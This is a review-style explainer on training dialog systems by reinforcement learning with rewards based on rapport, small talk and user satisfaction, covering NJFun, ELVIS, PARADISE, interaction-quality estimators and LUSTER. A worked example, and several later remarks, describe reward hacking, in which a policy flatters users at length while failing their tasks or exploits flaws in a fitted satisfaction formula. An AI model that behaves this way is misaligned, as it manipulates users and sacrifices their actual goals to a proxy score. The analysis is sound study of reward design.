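# Rapport, small talk, self-disclosure and user satisfaction as rewards in dialog systems trained by reinforcement learning

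## How a dialog system is trained with a reward, and where social signals enter

A dialog system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text. Some help with a task, such as booking a table or finding a museum, and others keep up open-ended conversation. One way to build them is reinforcement learning, in which designers let the system try different replies instead of scripting the correct ones. They score the resulting conversations and adjust the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. This score, called the reward, has traditionally measured whether the user got what they came for and how long that took.

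Researchers and companies have also included people's reactions in the reward. A social signal is anything observed or reported that indicates how the user feels about the conversation or the system, such as a rating, a smile, a thank-you or a long session. The social reward is the part of the reward based on such a signal. The task reward is the part for completing the user's task, usually minus a small penalty per turn. A system trained on both will move toward whatever mix of social and task behavior earns the highest total reward, so it matters a good deal how the two parts are calculated and combined.

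### The dialog as a decision process

NJFun was a small experimental telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) describes it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.

A state is a summary of the conversation so far. NJFun's state had seven features, including which fact the system was asking for (activity, town or time of day), how confident the speech recognizer was, and how many times the system had already asked. Only 62 combinations could occur. An action is what the system does next. In 42 of the states, NJFun could choose between two actions, such as confirming what it had heard or moving on. The dialog policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. With two choices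 in each of 42 states, there are 2⁴² possible policies, more than four trillion, which is too many to build and compare one by one.

The reward is a number that follows an action. In NJFun it was zero until the conversation ended, which raises an obvious problem: how does an early question get credit for a good ending? The usual tool is the Q-value, the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on:

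Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and "max" takes the value of the best action available in each. To estimate the probabilities, Singh and colleagues had 54 people talk to a version of NJFun that chose at random between its two options, and counted how often each action led to each next state. Applying the equation repeatedly passes the final reward back to the early choices that tended to lead to it. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

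The symbol γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. A policy aims for the largest discounted return, which Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, write for a dialog of T turns as

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ (the last term being the reward on the final turn).

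They set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so 20 points five turns away count as 19.0 now. At γ = 0.8, the same 20 points would count as 6.6. Discounting matters for social behavior because the benefits of such behavior often come late. Under heavy discounting, a joke that takes up a turn now and makes the user more forthcoming later looks like a poor move.

The reward values are a convention. Casanueva and colleagues give 20 points for success and subtract one per turn. *Adaptive Dialog Policy Learning with Hindsight and User Modeling* (2020) adds a large penalty for failure. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016) gives up to 2 points, depending on how high the right answer ranks in a list, and subtracts a tenth of a point per turn.

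*Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) shows that the size of the success reward affects how the policy behaves. If it is too large, the policy repeats itself irritatingly as long as the dialog ends well. If it is too small, the policy offers something before finding out what the user wants. With the penalty fixed at one point per turn, Ultes and colleagues chose success rewards from 14 to 47 across six simulated domains. For laptop shopping, raising the reward from 20 to 47 increased success from 44.6% to 54.6% and lengthened the average dialog from 7.5 turns to 8.7. For Cambridge restaurants, their choice of 14 was a mistake that slightly lowered success. A rapport score adds a third part to the reward, and unlike success and turns, which are easy to count, it has no natural unit.

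### Simulated users and learned rewards

A dialog system that learns by trial and error needs many conversations. A stored collection can't supply them, because what a user says next depends on what the system just said, and a new policy leads to conversations that nobody recorded. Training with real people is slow and expensive, and their moods and tiredness make it harder to compare policies. Most researchers in the field therefore use a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Casanueva and colleagues used one to train each policy on 4,000 dialogs, and repeated the training ten times with different random starting points.

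*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) describes the common "agenda-based" user simulator. The simulator starts with a random goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant, and a stack of things to say. It checks whether the system's offer meets every constraint, sometimes changes its goal partway, and then asks for details such as the phone number. The dialog succeeds if the final offer matches the latest goal and the system has answered every question. A program can check this exactly because the simulator stores the goal.

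When the caller is a real person, there is no record of their goal to check the result against. One remedy is a reward model, which is trained to predict a rating or reaction, and its prediction is used as the reward. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021) describes a system that combined a neural network, pretrained to predict success, with a reward function that kept learning alongside the policy.

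Social signals make both tools less reliable. A simulator can check a restaurant against a list of constraints, but its programmers have to invent a rule for whether the simulated user enjoyed the conversation, or learn one from data. Akalin and Loutfi (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, note that simulating a person requires a predictive model of human interactive behavior and social norms. Such a model is close to what the policy is supposed to learn.

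### From dialog acts to free text

NJFun chose between prompts that a person had written. The policies of Casanueva and colleagues chose among dialog acts, such as requesting or confirming a detail, and left the wording to another component. A language model can produce the wording itself, so the action can be a whole utterance or a single word.

*Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google Assistant feature that chats about animals. Several content sources propose candidate utterances, and the policy picks among them. The team avoided word-by-word actions because there are too many possible sentences and it is hard to tell which word earned the reward. By contrast, LUSTER, the system in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is a language model that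 writes its planned dialog act, an emotional stance and then the reply, piece by piece. Training adjusts the probability of each piece.

State, action, policy and reward mean the same as before, but a language model has much more freedom in what it says. It can flatter a user in countless wordings, even if no designer listed flattery as an action, whereas a policy limited to two fixed prompts cannot. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word choices move away from those of the original language model, to keep training from changing the text too much.

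### Four places for a social signal

A social signal can be part of the reward, the state or the actions, or it can be used only in the evaluation. Papers often call a system "social" or "emotion-aware" in all of these cases, although the signal does something different in each.

A policy has a direct incentive to raise a social signal only if that signal is part of the reward. If the signal is only in the state, the policy can respond to the user's mood but isn't rewarded for improving it. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot by Hemminghaus and Kopp that tracked a person's gaze and speech during a memory game but was rewarded for helping the person find matching cards. Papangelis, Zhao and Cassell (2014) proposed keeping a running estimate of rapport, a felt harmony between two speakers, and using it to choose a conversational strategy.

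The social element can be one of the system's actions, such as telling a joke or making a personal remark. Romero, Zhao and Cassell built a "social reasoner" that selects the style in which a system delivers information, to build rapport. The movie-promotion system in *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content* mixes everyday conversation into its task, under a policy trained for coherence and consistency. People who tried it rated it as more engaging than a purely task-oriented version and completed the task more often, so small talk may help with the task itself.

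NJFun is an example of the last case. It asked callers to say "good", "so-so" or "bad" at the end of a call, but its policy was optimized for task completion. LUSTER uses social signals in all four places. The model estimates the user's emotion, picks a stance such as compassionate or enthusiastic, receives a reward of +1, 0 or −1 for the emotion in the user's next turn, and is scored on sentiment at the end.

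Signals also differ in how designers collect them. Designers ask users directly for some signals. In one study that Akalin and Loutfi cover, users pressed buttons worth +1 or −1 to tune a robot's way of speaking. But people give feedback less often as they get bored, and they tend to favor praise.

Other signals can be observed without any effort from the user, but their meaning can be ambiguous. One robot in the survey used the time a person spent gazing at it as a sign of discomfort, which it was meant to reduce. Another was meant to attract attention, which it estimated from the direction of the person's face, so a glance that counted against the first robot could count in favor of this one.

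The system infers the remaining signals. A chess companion for children used smiles, gaze and the state of the game to estimate the probability that the child was in a good mood, and the change in that estimate became the reward. Predicted satisfaction and rapport are also inferred signals, and any error in the prediction becomes an error in the reward used for training.

### One conversation, three plans

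A made-up example shows how much depends on the weight of the social reward. Suppose a system earns 20 points for success and loses one per turn, with no discounting. At the end of the dialog, it also receives a rapport score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight w. The system can go straight to the task, add some small talk, or flatter the user throughout.

| Plan | Turns | Success | Rapport | Expected task reward | Expected total |
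|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct | 6 | 80% | 0.2 | 16 − 6 = 10 | 10 + 0.2w |
| B: small talk | 8 | 85% | 0.6 | 17 − 8 = 9 | 9 + 0.6w |
| C: flattery | 12 | 60% | 0.95 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 + 0.95w |

When w is zero, the direct plan earns the highest reward. Small talk earns more than the direct plan once 0.4w exceeds 1, or w exceeds 2.5. Flattery earns more than small talk once 0.35w exceeds 9, or w exceeds about 25.7. Above that, the best policy flatters people for twelve turns and fails four out of ten of them. Reward hacking, meaning raising the measured reward by a route the designers did not want, can happen without any malfunction, simply because a weight is set too high.

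The thresholds depend on the rest of the reward. If success is rewarded with 47 points, the top of the range that Ultes and colleagues chose, small talk beats the direct plan even without a social reward, because five extra percentage points of success add 2.35 points, which outweighs the penalty for two extra turns. The timing of the rapport score matters even more. If the score arrives on every turn instead of once at the end, plan C collects 11.4w against 4.8w for plan B, because longer conversations receive the score more often. Flattery then wins from a weight of about 1.4.

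Real systems sometimes show the same trade-off. In simulation, Feng and colleagues took a LUSTER model that already recognized emotions and trained it on the sentiment reward alone. Average sentiment rose from 0.342 to 0.404 on a scale from −1 to 1, while task success fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. When they repeated this with a different underlying language model, task success rose from 47.5% to 49.8%.

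### Three questions to ask of any study

Few studies do well on all three of these criteria: measuring real users, measuring an outcome other than the signal the system trained on, and comparing the system with the same system without the social reward.

Paid raters' scores can be a poor guide to how users will respond. Cohen and colleagues trained their policies on crowd workers' ratings of individual utterances, had raters score whole conversations, and then ran a live test on Google Assistant. The version raters scored lowest did best with users. Compared with the existing system, its conversations ran about 30% longer, explicit positive feedback rose 32% and negative feedback fell 18%. The version raters scored highest drew 27% more negative feedback than the existing system. Simulated users are even further removed from real ones. In the LUSTER study, paid participants typed much shorter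 requests than the simulator did.

An independent measure is most clearly needed when a simulator is used to score the system. LUSTER's simulated sentiment score came from the same program that supplied its emotion reward, so a rise in that score mostly confirms that the training worked. A separate check of whether replies correctly expressed the facts the system had planned to give was more informative. On that check, errors rose from 1.50% to 2.19% when sentiment was the only reward.

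Otherwise careful studies often make weak comparisons. *A framework to co-optimize task and social dialogue policies using Reinforcement Learning* (Pecune et al., 2020) compares two versions of one agent and finds that the version that adapts to users' conversational goals performs better than the one that doesn't. This design ties the gain to that adaptation. The live test at Google could not isolate the effect of social signals in this way, because the existing system had learned from the same kind of crowd ratings. The test mainly measured the value of planning ahead.

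In LUSTER's human study, participants rated their feelings after the conversation at 4.22 out of 5 for the full system and 4.05 for the basic one, but the basic one had no reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from the task reward rather than the sentiment reward. The sentiment reward was tested separately only in simulation, where adding it to a version already trained on task success raised sentiment from 0.339 to 0.352 and success from 56.9% to 58.0%.

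## User satisfaction: predicting a rating and training on it

User satisfaction is the user's own judgement of a conversation, which researchers usually collect with a questionnaire at the end. It can differ from task success, since a caller who gets the right bus time may still be annoyed that the system misheard the stop three times. Interaction quality is a similar score given by trained raters who go through a recorded conversation turn by turn, and their ratings may differ from the user's.

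In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) argue for training on satisfaction because the user decides whether to use the system again. They point out that researchers have relied on task success because it correlates with satisfaction. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2011; first published in 2000) saw a problem with using satisfaction alone, since a system also has to help people get something done. Walker considered completion and speed just as incomplete on their own, so the reward had to combine the measures.

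### PARADISE: turning ratings into a formula

Danieli and Gerbino compared two telephone agents for train timetables. Agent A asked callers to confirm what it had heard. Agent B included what it had heard in its next question and left callers to object if it was wrong. Agent A got more calls right but took about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell whether accuracy or speed mattered more.

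Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed letting users' ratings decide. Researchers record conversations, ask each user for a rating, and run a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the ratings from measurable features of the conversations. The result is a formula:

Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success corrected for luck:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

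P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that came out right, and P(E) is the share that would come out right by chance. In the paper's invented data, agent A gets 79.5% of details right and 7.9% would be right by chance, so κ is 0.777. Agent B gets 59% right, for a κ of 0.555. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of "repair" utterances, which clear up a misunderstanding. N(x) is x minus its average, divided by its standard deviation, which puts a success score and a count of utterances on the same scale. The weights α and w come from the regression.

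The paper works through a small example with 16 imaginary users, eight for each agent. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they account for 92% of the variance in the ratings. Agent A's users have an average κ of 0.83 and 27 repair utterances, against 0.75 and 18.5 for all 16 users. That puts agent A 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above average on repairs:

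Performance of A = 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

Agent B scores +0.44. The less accurate agent scores higher because these users mind repairs so much, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The formula leaves out the total number of utterances because it rises and falls almost in step with repairs (a correlation of 0.91). This does no harm when comparing the two agents, but a policy trained on the formula could add any number of utterances without lowering its reward, as long as they weren't repairs. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks without checking it.

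The formula was attractive for reinforcement learning because, once researchers had the weights, they could predict satisfaction from the record of a call without asking the caller.

### An email agent trained on predicted satisfaction

Walker, Fromer and Narayanan (1998), in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, used the fitted formula as the reward for ELVIS, an experimental agent that read people their email over the phone. ELVIS first tried different strategies in 232 conversations with summer interns and graduate students. The researchers fitted the formula to the students' ratings, used it to compute a predicted score for each conversation, and attached that score to the conversation's final state. The Q-value equation then passed the score back to the earlier choices.

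ELVIS could lead the conversation by asking for one piece of information at a time ("system initiative") or wait for the caller to say what they wanted ("mixed initiative"). It also had several ways to summarize a folder and to handle a request that matched more than one message. After 108 conversations, the estimated value of system initiative was 0.249, against −0.174 for mixed initiative, and the trend was visible within 50 conversations. The estimates for the summaries had not all settled after 124.

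Walker then ran a fuller version, with 73 people and 219 training calls, and tested the learned policy on new callers. The satisfaction survey asked whether ELVIS was easy to understand, whether it replied quickly, whether the caller would use it regularly, and so on, for a total between 8 and 40. This time the regression gave

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

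with every measure rescaled as before. Completion means that the caller reported having finished the task. Recognition is how well the system understood the caller, interruptions are how often callers talked over it, and rejections are how often it said it hadn't understood. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and 38% on calls held back from the fitting. So about three-fifths of what made one caller happier than another was missing from the reward.

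Under the learned policy, the system kept the initiative, immediately began reading the first matching message, and chose for itself whether to summarize by sender or subject. In questionnaires, six new users rated it 31.7 on average, compared with 27.5 in the training calls (p = 0.047). But the training average included mixed-initiative calls, which scored 25.0. Compared with the system-initiative training calls, which averaged 28.9, the gain was only 2.8 points.

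Calls also became longer, from 312 seconds to 369. The formula did not penalize length, and callers apparently tolerated it. In training, the mixed-initiative calls had been the shortest and the least liked, probably because ELVIS recognized less of what people said in them (a recognition score of 0.72, against 0.88 under system initiative). A reward that subtracts a point for every turn would have favored the strategy callers liked least. Walker notes that a reward for completion alone would not have distinguished the strategies, because people could finish the tasks with any of them.

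There is reason to doubt that such a formula would hold under a very different policy. Efficiency measures contributed to satisfaction in the 1998 fit but dropped out of the later fit to the same system. The later formula also gives rejections a positive weight, so, other things being equal, it predicts happier callers when ELVIS says more often that it hasn't understood. This may be an artifact of the fit, since the recognition score already takes rejections into account. ELVIS couldn't exploit it because it didn't choose when to reject an utterance, but a policy that did might well have learned to reject utterances unnecessarily.

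Walker was also concerned that all of the callers were novices. People who use an email agent every day may come to prefer a different style, and the formula would then need fitting again.

### NJFun: completion without satisfaction

Singh and colleagues instead trained NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, on task completion and then checked whether satisfaction also improved. The reward was 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, town and time of day in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. The random version used for training produced 311 conversations, and another 21 people then tried the learned policy in 124 conversations.

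The policy opened with "How may I help you?" and usually became more directive when it had to ask again. It mostly asked for confirmation when the speech recognizer's confidence was low. Callers filled in a short survey after each call.

| Measure | Scale | Training | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
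| Recognition of the three details | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Overall: good, so-so or bad | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The completion rate rose from 52% to 64%, but none of the five opinion measures changed significantly, and three fell slightly. With only 21 test users, the study could easily have missed a small change in satisfaction. Still, if task completion were a good proxy for satisfaction, a rise of 12 percentage points should have improved the ratings at least a little.

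Singh and colleagues found that fewer people were very pleased or very displeased with the learned policy than with the random one, but they had no firm explanation. They also found that the learned policy suited people with some practice. Task completion rose from 46% to 69% on the third to sixth tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, although that drop was not statistically significant. If the drop was real, the learned policy was worse for newcomers, which might partly explain why opinions didn't improve.

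### Spreading one score over a whole conversation

A rating at the end of a call doesn't show which turn led to it, so learning from it is slow. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) looked for a way to divide such a score among the steps of the conversation. They designed their method for expert scores but tested it on callers' own ratings, from −1 to 1, of 740 calls to a service that booked visits from a telephone technician.

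One of their two algorithms estimates a value V for each state, meaning the score to expect from a call that has reached that point. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

R(s, s′) = γV(s′) − V(s)

and the call begins with a reward equal to the value of the opening state. Suppose, with no discounting, that the opening state is worth 0.2, a state in which the system has offered a date is worth 0.5, and a booked appointment is worth 0.8. The caller's progress earns 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.3, which adds up to 0.8. The values along the way always cancel like this and leave only the value of the last state. The policy gets feedback sooner, but the total can distinguish a good call from a bad one only if the two end in different states.

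The other algorithm skips the values and gives each transition between states its own reward. It picks these rewards by least squares, minimizing

Σ (r(D) − P(D))²

where r(D) is the discounted sum of the rewards in call D and P(D) is the score that the call received.

El Asri and colleagues used 540 calls for training and 200 for testing. The average gap between the inferred rewards and the callers' ratings was 0.31 for the first algorithm and 0.29 for the second, on a scale two points wide. When they replaced the ratings with an artificial score computed from completion, silences, recognition failures and turns, the gaps shrank to 0.03 and 0.07. The algorithms could recover a score well when it depended only on what the system recorded, but real callers also cared about other things. Some accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and gave the call a poor rating, while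 the system recorded only a successful booking.

A hang-up is also hard to interpret. El Asri and colleagues cite an example from Paek and Pieraccini in which a caller to a flight reservation line hangs up after hearing the price. The caller may have wanted only the price or may have given up, and even an expert with a transcript could not always tell which.

The study inferred the rewards but did not train a policy on them. It also raises doubts about PARADISE as an alternative. It cites Larsen's objection that nobody had justified assuming a linear relationship between satisfaction and its causes, and adds that a working system often can't tell whether it completed the task.

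### Interaction quality: raters in place of users

Ultes and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by having experts, rather than users, rate the conversations. People who rate their own calls differ widely in how they use the scale, so similar conversations can get very different scores. Experts working from recordings are more consistent. At each turn, they rate the whole conversation up to that point from 5 (satisfied) to 1 (extremely unsatisfied).

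The training data came from Let's Go, a telephone service that gave Pittsburgh bus times to callers who actually needed them. Three experts rated each of 4,885 turns in 200 conversations, and the median of their scores became the label. Ultes and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the label from 16 features. These included whether the speech recognizer had understood the caller, how confident it was, and whether the system was repeating its last question, as well as totals and averages over the last three exchanges and the whole call. None of the features was specific to buses, so in principle the same estimator could score a conversation about hotels.

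Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, replaced the hand-made totals with a recurrent neural network. The network carries information from each exchange to the next, so it can learn how earlier problems affect the current score. It processes the conversation so far both forward and backward, and an attention mechanism then weights each exchange.

Ultes measured accuracy separately for each of the five scores and averaged the results, so guessing would get 0.20. The network reached 0.75 under the usual method of testing. That method was flawed because each example was a conversation up to some turn, so the first ten turns of a call could be in the training data and the first eleven in the test data. When Ultes kept all of a conversation's examples in either the training data or the test data, the network's accuracy dropped to 0.54, and the older classifier's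 dropped to 0.44 from a reported 0.55. Human performance on the task is 0.69. Of the network's predictions, 94% were within one point of the label.

### From bus times to restaurants and laptops

The reward adds the predicted score to the familiar penalty for each turn. For a conversation of T turns with a final interaction quality of iq, it is

R = −T + 5(iq − 1)

This has the same range as the usual task reward, which is 20 points for success minus one point per turn, so the two are easy to compare.

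Ultes and colleagues print two successful restaurant conversations that show the difference between training on task success and training on interaction quality. The policy trained on task success repeated its greeting and asked about the price range three times. Its conversation took seven exchanges and received an interaction quality of 1. The conversation from the policy trained on interaction quality took six exchanges and received a 4. The task rewards for the two conversations are close, at 13 and 14 points respectively, while the interaction-quality rewards are −7 and 9.

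A prediction that is off by one point of interaction quality changes the reward as much as five turns do, so it looks less harmless than Ultes suggests in saying that such errors have little impact on the reward. The factor of 5 is also the same in every domain. It gives interaction quality the same 20-point range that success usually has, but Ultes and colleagues chose different success rewards for different domains in their reward-balancing study. They searched for those values using multi-objective reinforcement learning, which takes far fewer training conversations than retraining from scratch for each candidate weight.

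To see whether the estimator would transfer, Ultes and colleagues used it to train policies with simulated users in new domains, and compared these with policies trained on task success. They also corrupted some of the simulated users' utterances to imitate speech recognition errors. In the table, each pair gives the success rate after training on task success and then the success rate after training on interaction quality. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

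| Domain | No errors | 15% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 98%, 98% | 86%, 85% | 84%, 76%* |
| Cambridge hotels | 97%, 96% | 79%, 66%* | 62%, 55% |
| San Francisco restaurants | 93%, 93% | 58%, 65% | 46%, 41% |
| San Francisco hotels | 94%, 93% | 71%, 67% | 51%, 50% |
| Laptops | 85%, 89% | 59%, 63% | 45%, 41% |
| TV | 92%, 86%* | 85%, 78%* | 69%, 68% |

Without errors, the policies trained on interaction quality did about as well in the five domains that the paper discusses, even though their reward contains no information about whether the user got, for example, the right hotel. The TV results, which appear in the paper's table but not in its discussion, are worse. At 30% errors, the success rate was lower in every domain, although only one of those differences was significant. Ultes and colleagues suggest that satisfaction is low in a noisy conversation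 whether or not the task succeeds, which makes it a weaker signal of success.

Predicted interaction quality rose in all of these comparisons, but the same estimator supplied both the prediction and the reward. In *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017) also used a simulator and found performance similar to or better than that with a success reward.

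The recurrent estimator seems to have helped with noise. At 30% errors, Ultes reports average success rates over the five domains of 82% with the recurrent estimator, 81% with the older one and 83% with the success reward. Conversations averaged 7.7 turns with the recurrent estimator and about 8.2 with the other two. These differences are small, and the study had no human users.

In the 2017 study, Ultes and colleagues recruited people online to phone a restaurant system, and trained policies on three different rewards: reported success, estimated interaction quality, and the caller's own satisfaction on a six-point scale. All three led to similar success rates. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the policies trained on interaction quality or callers' satisfaction ratings than with those trained on success. Ultes and Maier (2021) bring together the recurrent estimator, the transfer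 experiments and this comparison in *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains*.

So the experts' scores were a usable substitute for the callers', but in this simple task the callers' own ratings also worked, despite their variability. The estimator's main advantage is that, once it exists, callers don't have to answer a question at the end of a call. The experiment had only two policies for each reward, so it can't show which reward pleases people most.

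### Estimators that read the words

Ultes's features come from inside the speech recognizer, but commercial recognizers often return only the text, and a typed chat has no recognizer. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) therefore trained estimators on the words of 400 rated Let's Go conversations. The best was a recurrent network that summarizes each turn, then processes the summaries in order. It was only slightly more accurate than Ultes's network by the averaged measure (55% against 54%), but its ratings agreed better with the experts' when near misses received partial credit (0.74 against 0.65).

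The estimator worked best with a context of up to 100 turns. Annoyance in these calls can build up slowly. Conversations averaged 65 turns and ran as long as 200, with many misunderstandings and repeated questions, so an estimator that uses only the last few exchanges misses much of what may have annoyed the caller.

Rojas-Barahona then used the estimator as a reward in simulated bus inquiries. When callers had up to four constraints, such as origin and time, policies trained on interaction quality and on task success both succeeded 99% of the time. With six constraints, policies trained on task success succeeded 81% of the time, while those trained on interaction quality succeeded 97% of the time and had shorter conversations (8.9 turns instead of 11). A likely reason is that a graded score gives some credit to a failed conversation that went fairly well, while a success reward treats all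 failures of the same length alike. This partial credit helps in a hard task because a new policy often fails.

The advantage vanished outside the bus domain. When the same estimator supplied the reward for Cambridge restaurants, the success rate was 44%, with large differences between runs, compared with 99% for the success reward. An estimator that learns from words can pick up signs of dissatisfaction, many of them specific to buses. Ultes's narrower features had carried over far better.

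Rojas-Barahona also tried pretrained language models of the BERT family, which did worse than the recurrent network. The best reached 47% on the averaged measure, and one reached only 35%. The likely causes were the small number of rated conversations and a shortage of memory, which limited training with BERT to seven turns of each conversation. The memory problem has since largely gone away. The longest Let's Go conversation has about 6,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), which current language models can easily process at once. They can therefore use both the complaint in the caller's last sentence and the hundred turns before it, without access to a speech recognizer. This may not fix the problem of transfer, and Rojas-Barahona trained policies only with the recurrent network.

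### What a single number leaves out

The reward in all of this work is a single number per conversation or per step, whether it comes from a formula, a rater or a language model, and that number combines many different things. ELVIS's survey score included the clarity of its synthetic voice, which no choice of dialog strategy could improve. El Asri and colleagues wanted a questionnaire that covered only how the system managed the conversation. NJFun's averages stayed flat while strong opinions in both directions became rarer, so a system trained on the average would have received the same reward whether users were mildly content or divided.

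This is harder still in open-ended conversation, which often has no task whose completion the formula could include. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes sophisticated chatbots as too complex for PARADISE to assess effectively. Systems in public use have tended to use simpler signals, such as live ratings and heart reactions.

Both Ultes and colleagues and Rojas-Barahona suggest combining satisfaction with task success in future rewards. This would guard against a system that is pleasant but fails at the task, provided that the reward measures actual success. Walker could have measured actual success in ELVIS, since callers had written down the answers they got. The formula instead used callers' belief that they had succeeded, because earlier results had shown that this belief predicted satisfaction better than actual success did. The system therefore got the same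 credit for completion whether a caller had the right meeting room or only believed so.

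## Rapport: what it is, how it is scored and how it became a reward

Rapport is a felt harmony between two speakers, unlike satisfaction, which one person can rate alone. A rapport questionnaire that only one speaker fills in therefore covers half of it at best. Much of the work on rapport in dialog systems starts from a definition by Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (1990). They argue that rapport exists only in the interaction, not in either person, and that it has three components: mutual attention, positivity (friendliness and care) and coordination (the sense of being "in sync").

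Each component can occur without the others. Teenage boys about to start a verbal fight pay close attention to each other but aren't friendly. Old friends in a heated argument are well coordinated but not positive. Pedestrians at a busy crosswalk coordinate their steps while barely noticing one another.

The weight of each component changes as people get to know each other. Strangers are forming impressions of each other and following the rules of politeness, so attention and positivity matter most, and nobody expects perfect timing. Friends can disagree without harming the relationship, but awkward pauses and misunderstandings between them suggest that something is wrong. Over time, positivity therefore matters less, coordination matters more, and attention stays important. The weights also depend on the setting. Attention may count most when a doctor takes a patient's history, and positivity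 when two people meet at a party.

The shift in weights was a hypothesis. Almost all the studies that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal gathered were of first encounters, as are most of the experiments with dialog systems described below.

Rapport differs from liking, trust and satisfaction. A person can like someone who ignores them, but by this account they feel rapport only if the other person returns some of the warmth and attention. Trust is the expectation that someone will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. A patient may trust a surgeon even after an unfriendly consultation. A caller can be satisfied with a phone service that gives bus times without feeling any rapport with it.

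Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also point out that people can fake interest and warmth, and that the other person may still feel rapport. Coordination is harder to fake because it depends on understanding the other's perspective and is less under conscious control. In ordinary first encounters, smiling, nodding and leaning forward were all associated with more favorable impressions. Rewarding a system for rapport with strangers therefore favors the cues that are easiest to fake.

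### Rating half a minute at a time

To score rapport, researchers usually film a conversation, cut it into 30-second slices and ask outsiders to rate each one from 1 to 7. The raters get a short definition of rapport. They see the slices in random order so that they judge the rapport in each slice rather than the change from the previous one.

A computer could count smiles and nods instead. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal think counting works well enough for attention and positivity between strangers. They think coordination involves too many small movements to list, so they recommend asking for an overall impression of it. In one experiment they describe, judges watched split-screen videos of mothers and children. Some videos showed real interactions, and in others the researchers had combined separate recordings. The judges saw more synchrony in the real interactions, although nobody had told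 them which movements to look for.

Short clips do carry information. *FriendBench* (2026), a test of whether people and AI models can tell how well two speakers know each other, cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Ambady and Rosenthal. Judgments based on less than five minutes of behavior had a correlation of about 0.39 with objective outcomes, which accounts for about 15% of the variation, and longer viewing added little. But *An analysis of observation length requirements for machine understanding of human behaviors* (2019) cites a study by Carney and colleagues in which accuracy generally rose as clips grew from five seconds to five minutes. Judges could assess negative feeling equally well at any length but needed longer clips for positive feeling, so half-minute clips may reveal awkwardness better than warmth.

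Shuffling the slices also hides what came before each one. An insult may be teasing between friends or an offense between strangers, and a rater who sees only one slice may not be able to tell which. *FriendBench* cites a 2016 study in which the patterns of behavior that predicted rapport in 30-second slices differed between friends and strangers.

Researchers can lose more information after the scoring is done. *Statistical Verification of Computational Rapport Model* (2017) had three raters score each slice, then dropped every slice rated below 5 because it focused on building and maintaining rapport. A model fitted to the remaining slices has no examples of what damages rapport, and a policy would need those at least as much as examples of what builds it.

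A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show how rapport changed over time. A conversation that rises from 3 to 5 and one that falls from 5 to 3 both average 4, though most people would rather have another conversation like the first. *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (2026) therefore has entrants predict rapport window by window.

### Rapport as something two people manage

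Justine Cassell's group at Carnegie Mellon University made most of the early attempts to build rapport into a dialog policy. Zhao, Papangelis and Cassell (2014), in *Towards a Dyadic Computational Model of Rapport Management for Human-Virtual Agent Interaction*, built a model partly from recordings of pairs of teenagers, some friends and some strangers, tutoring each other in algebra.

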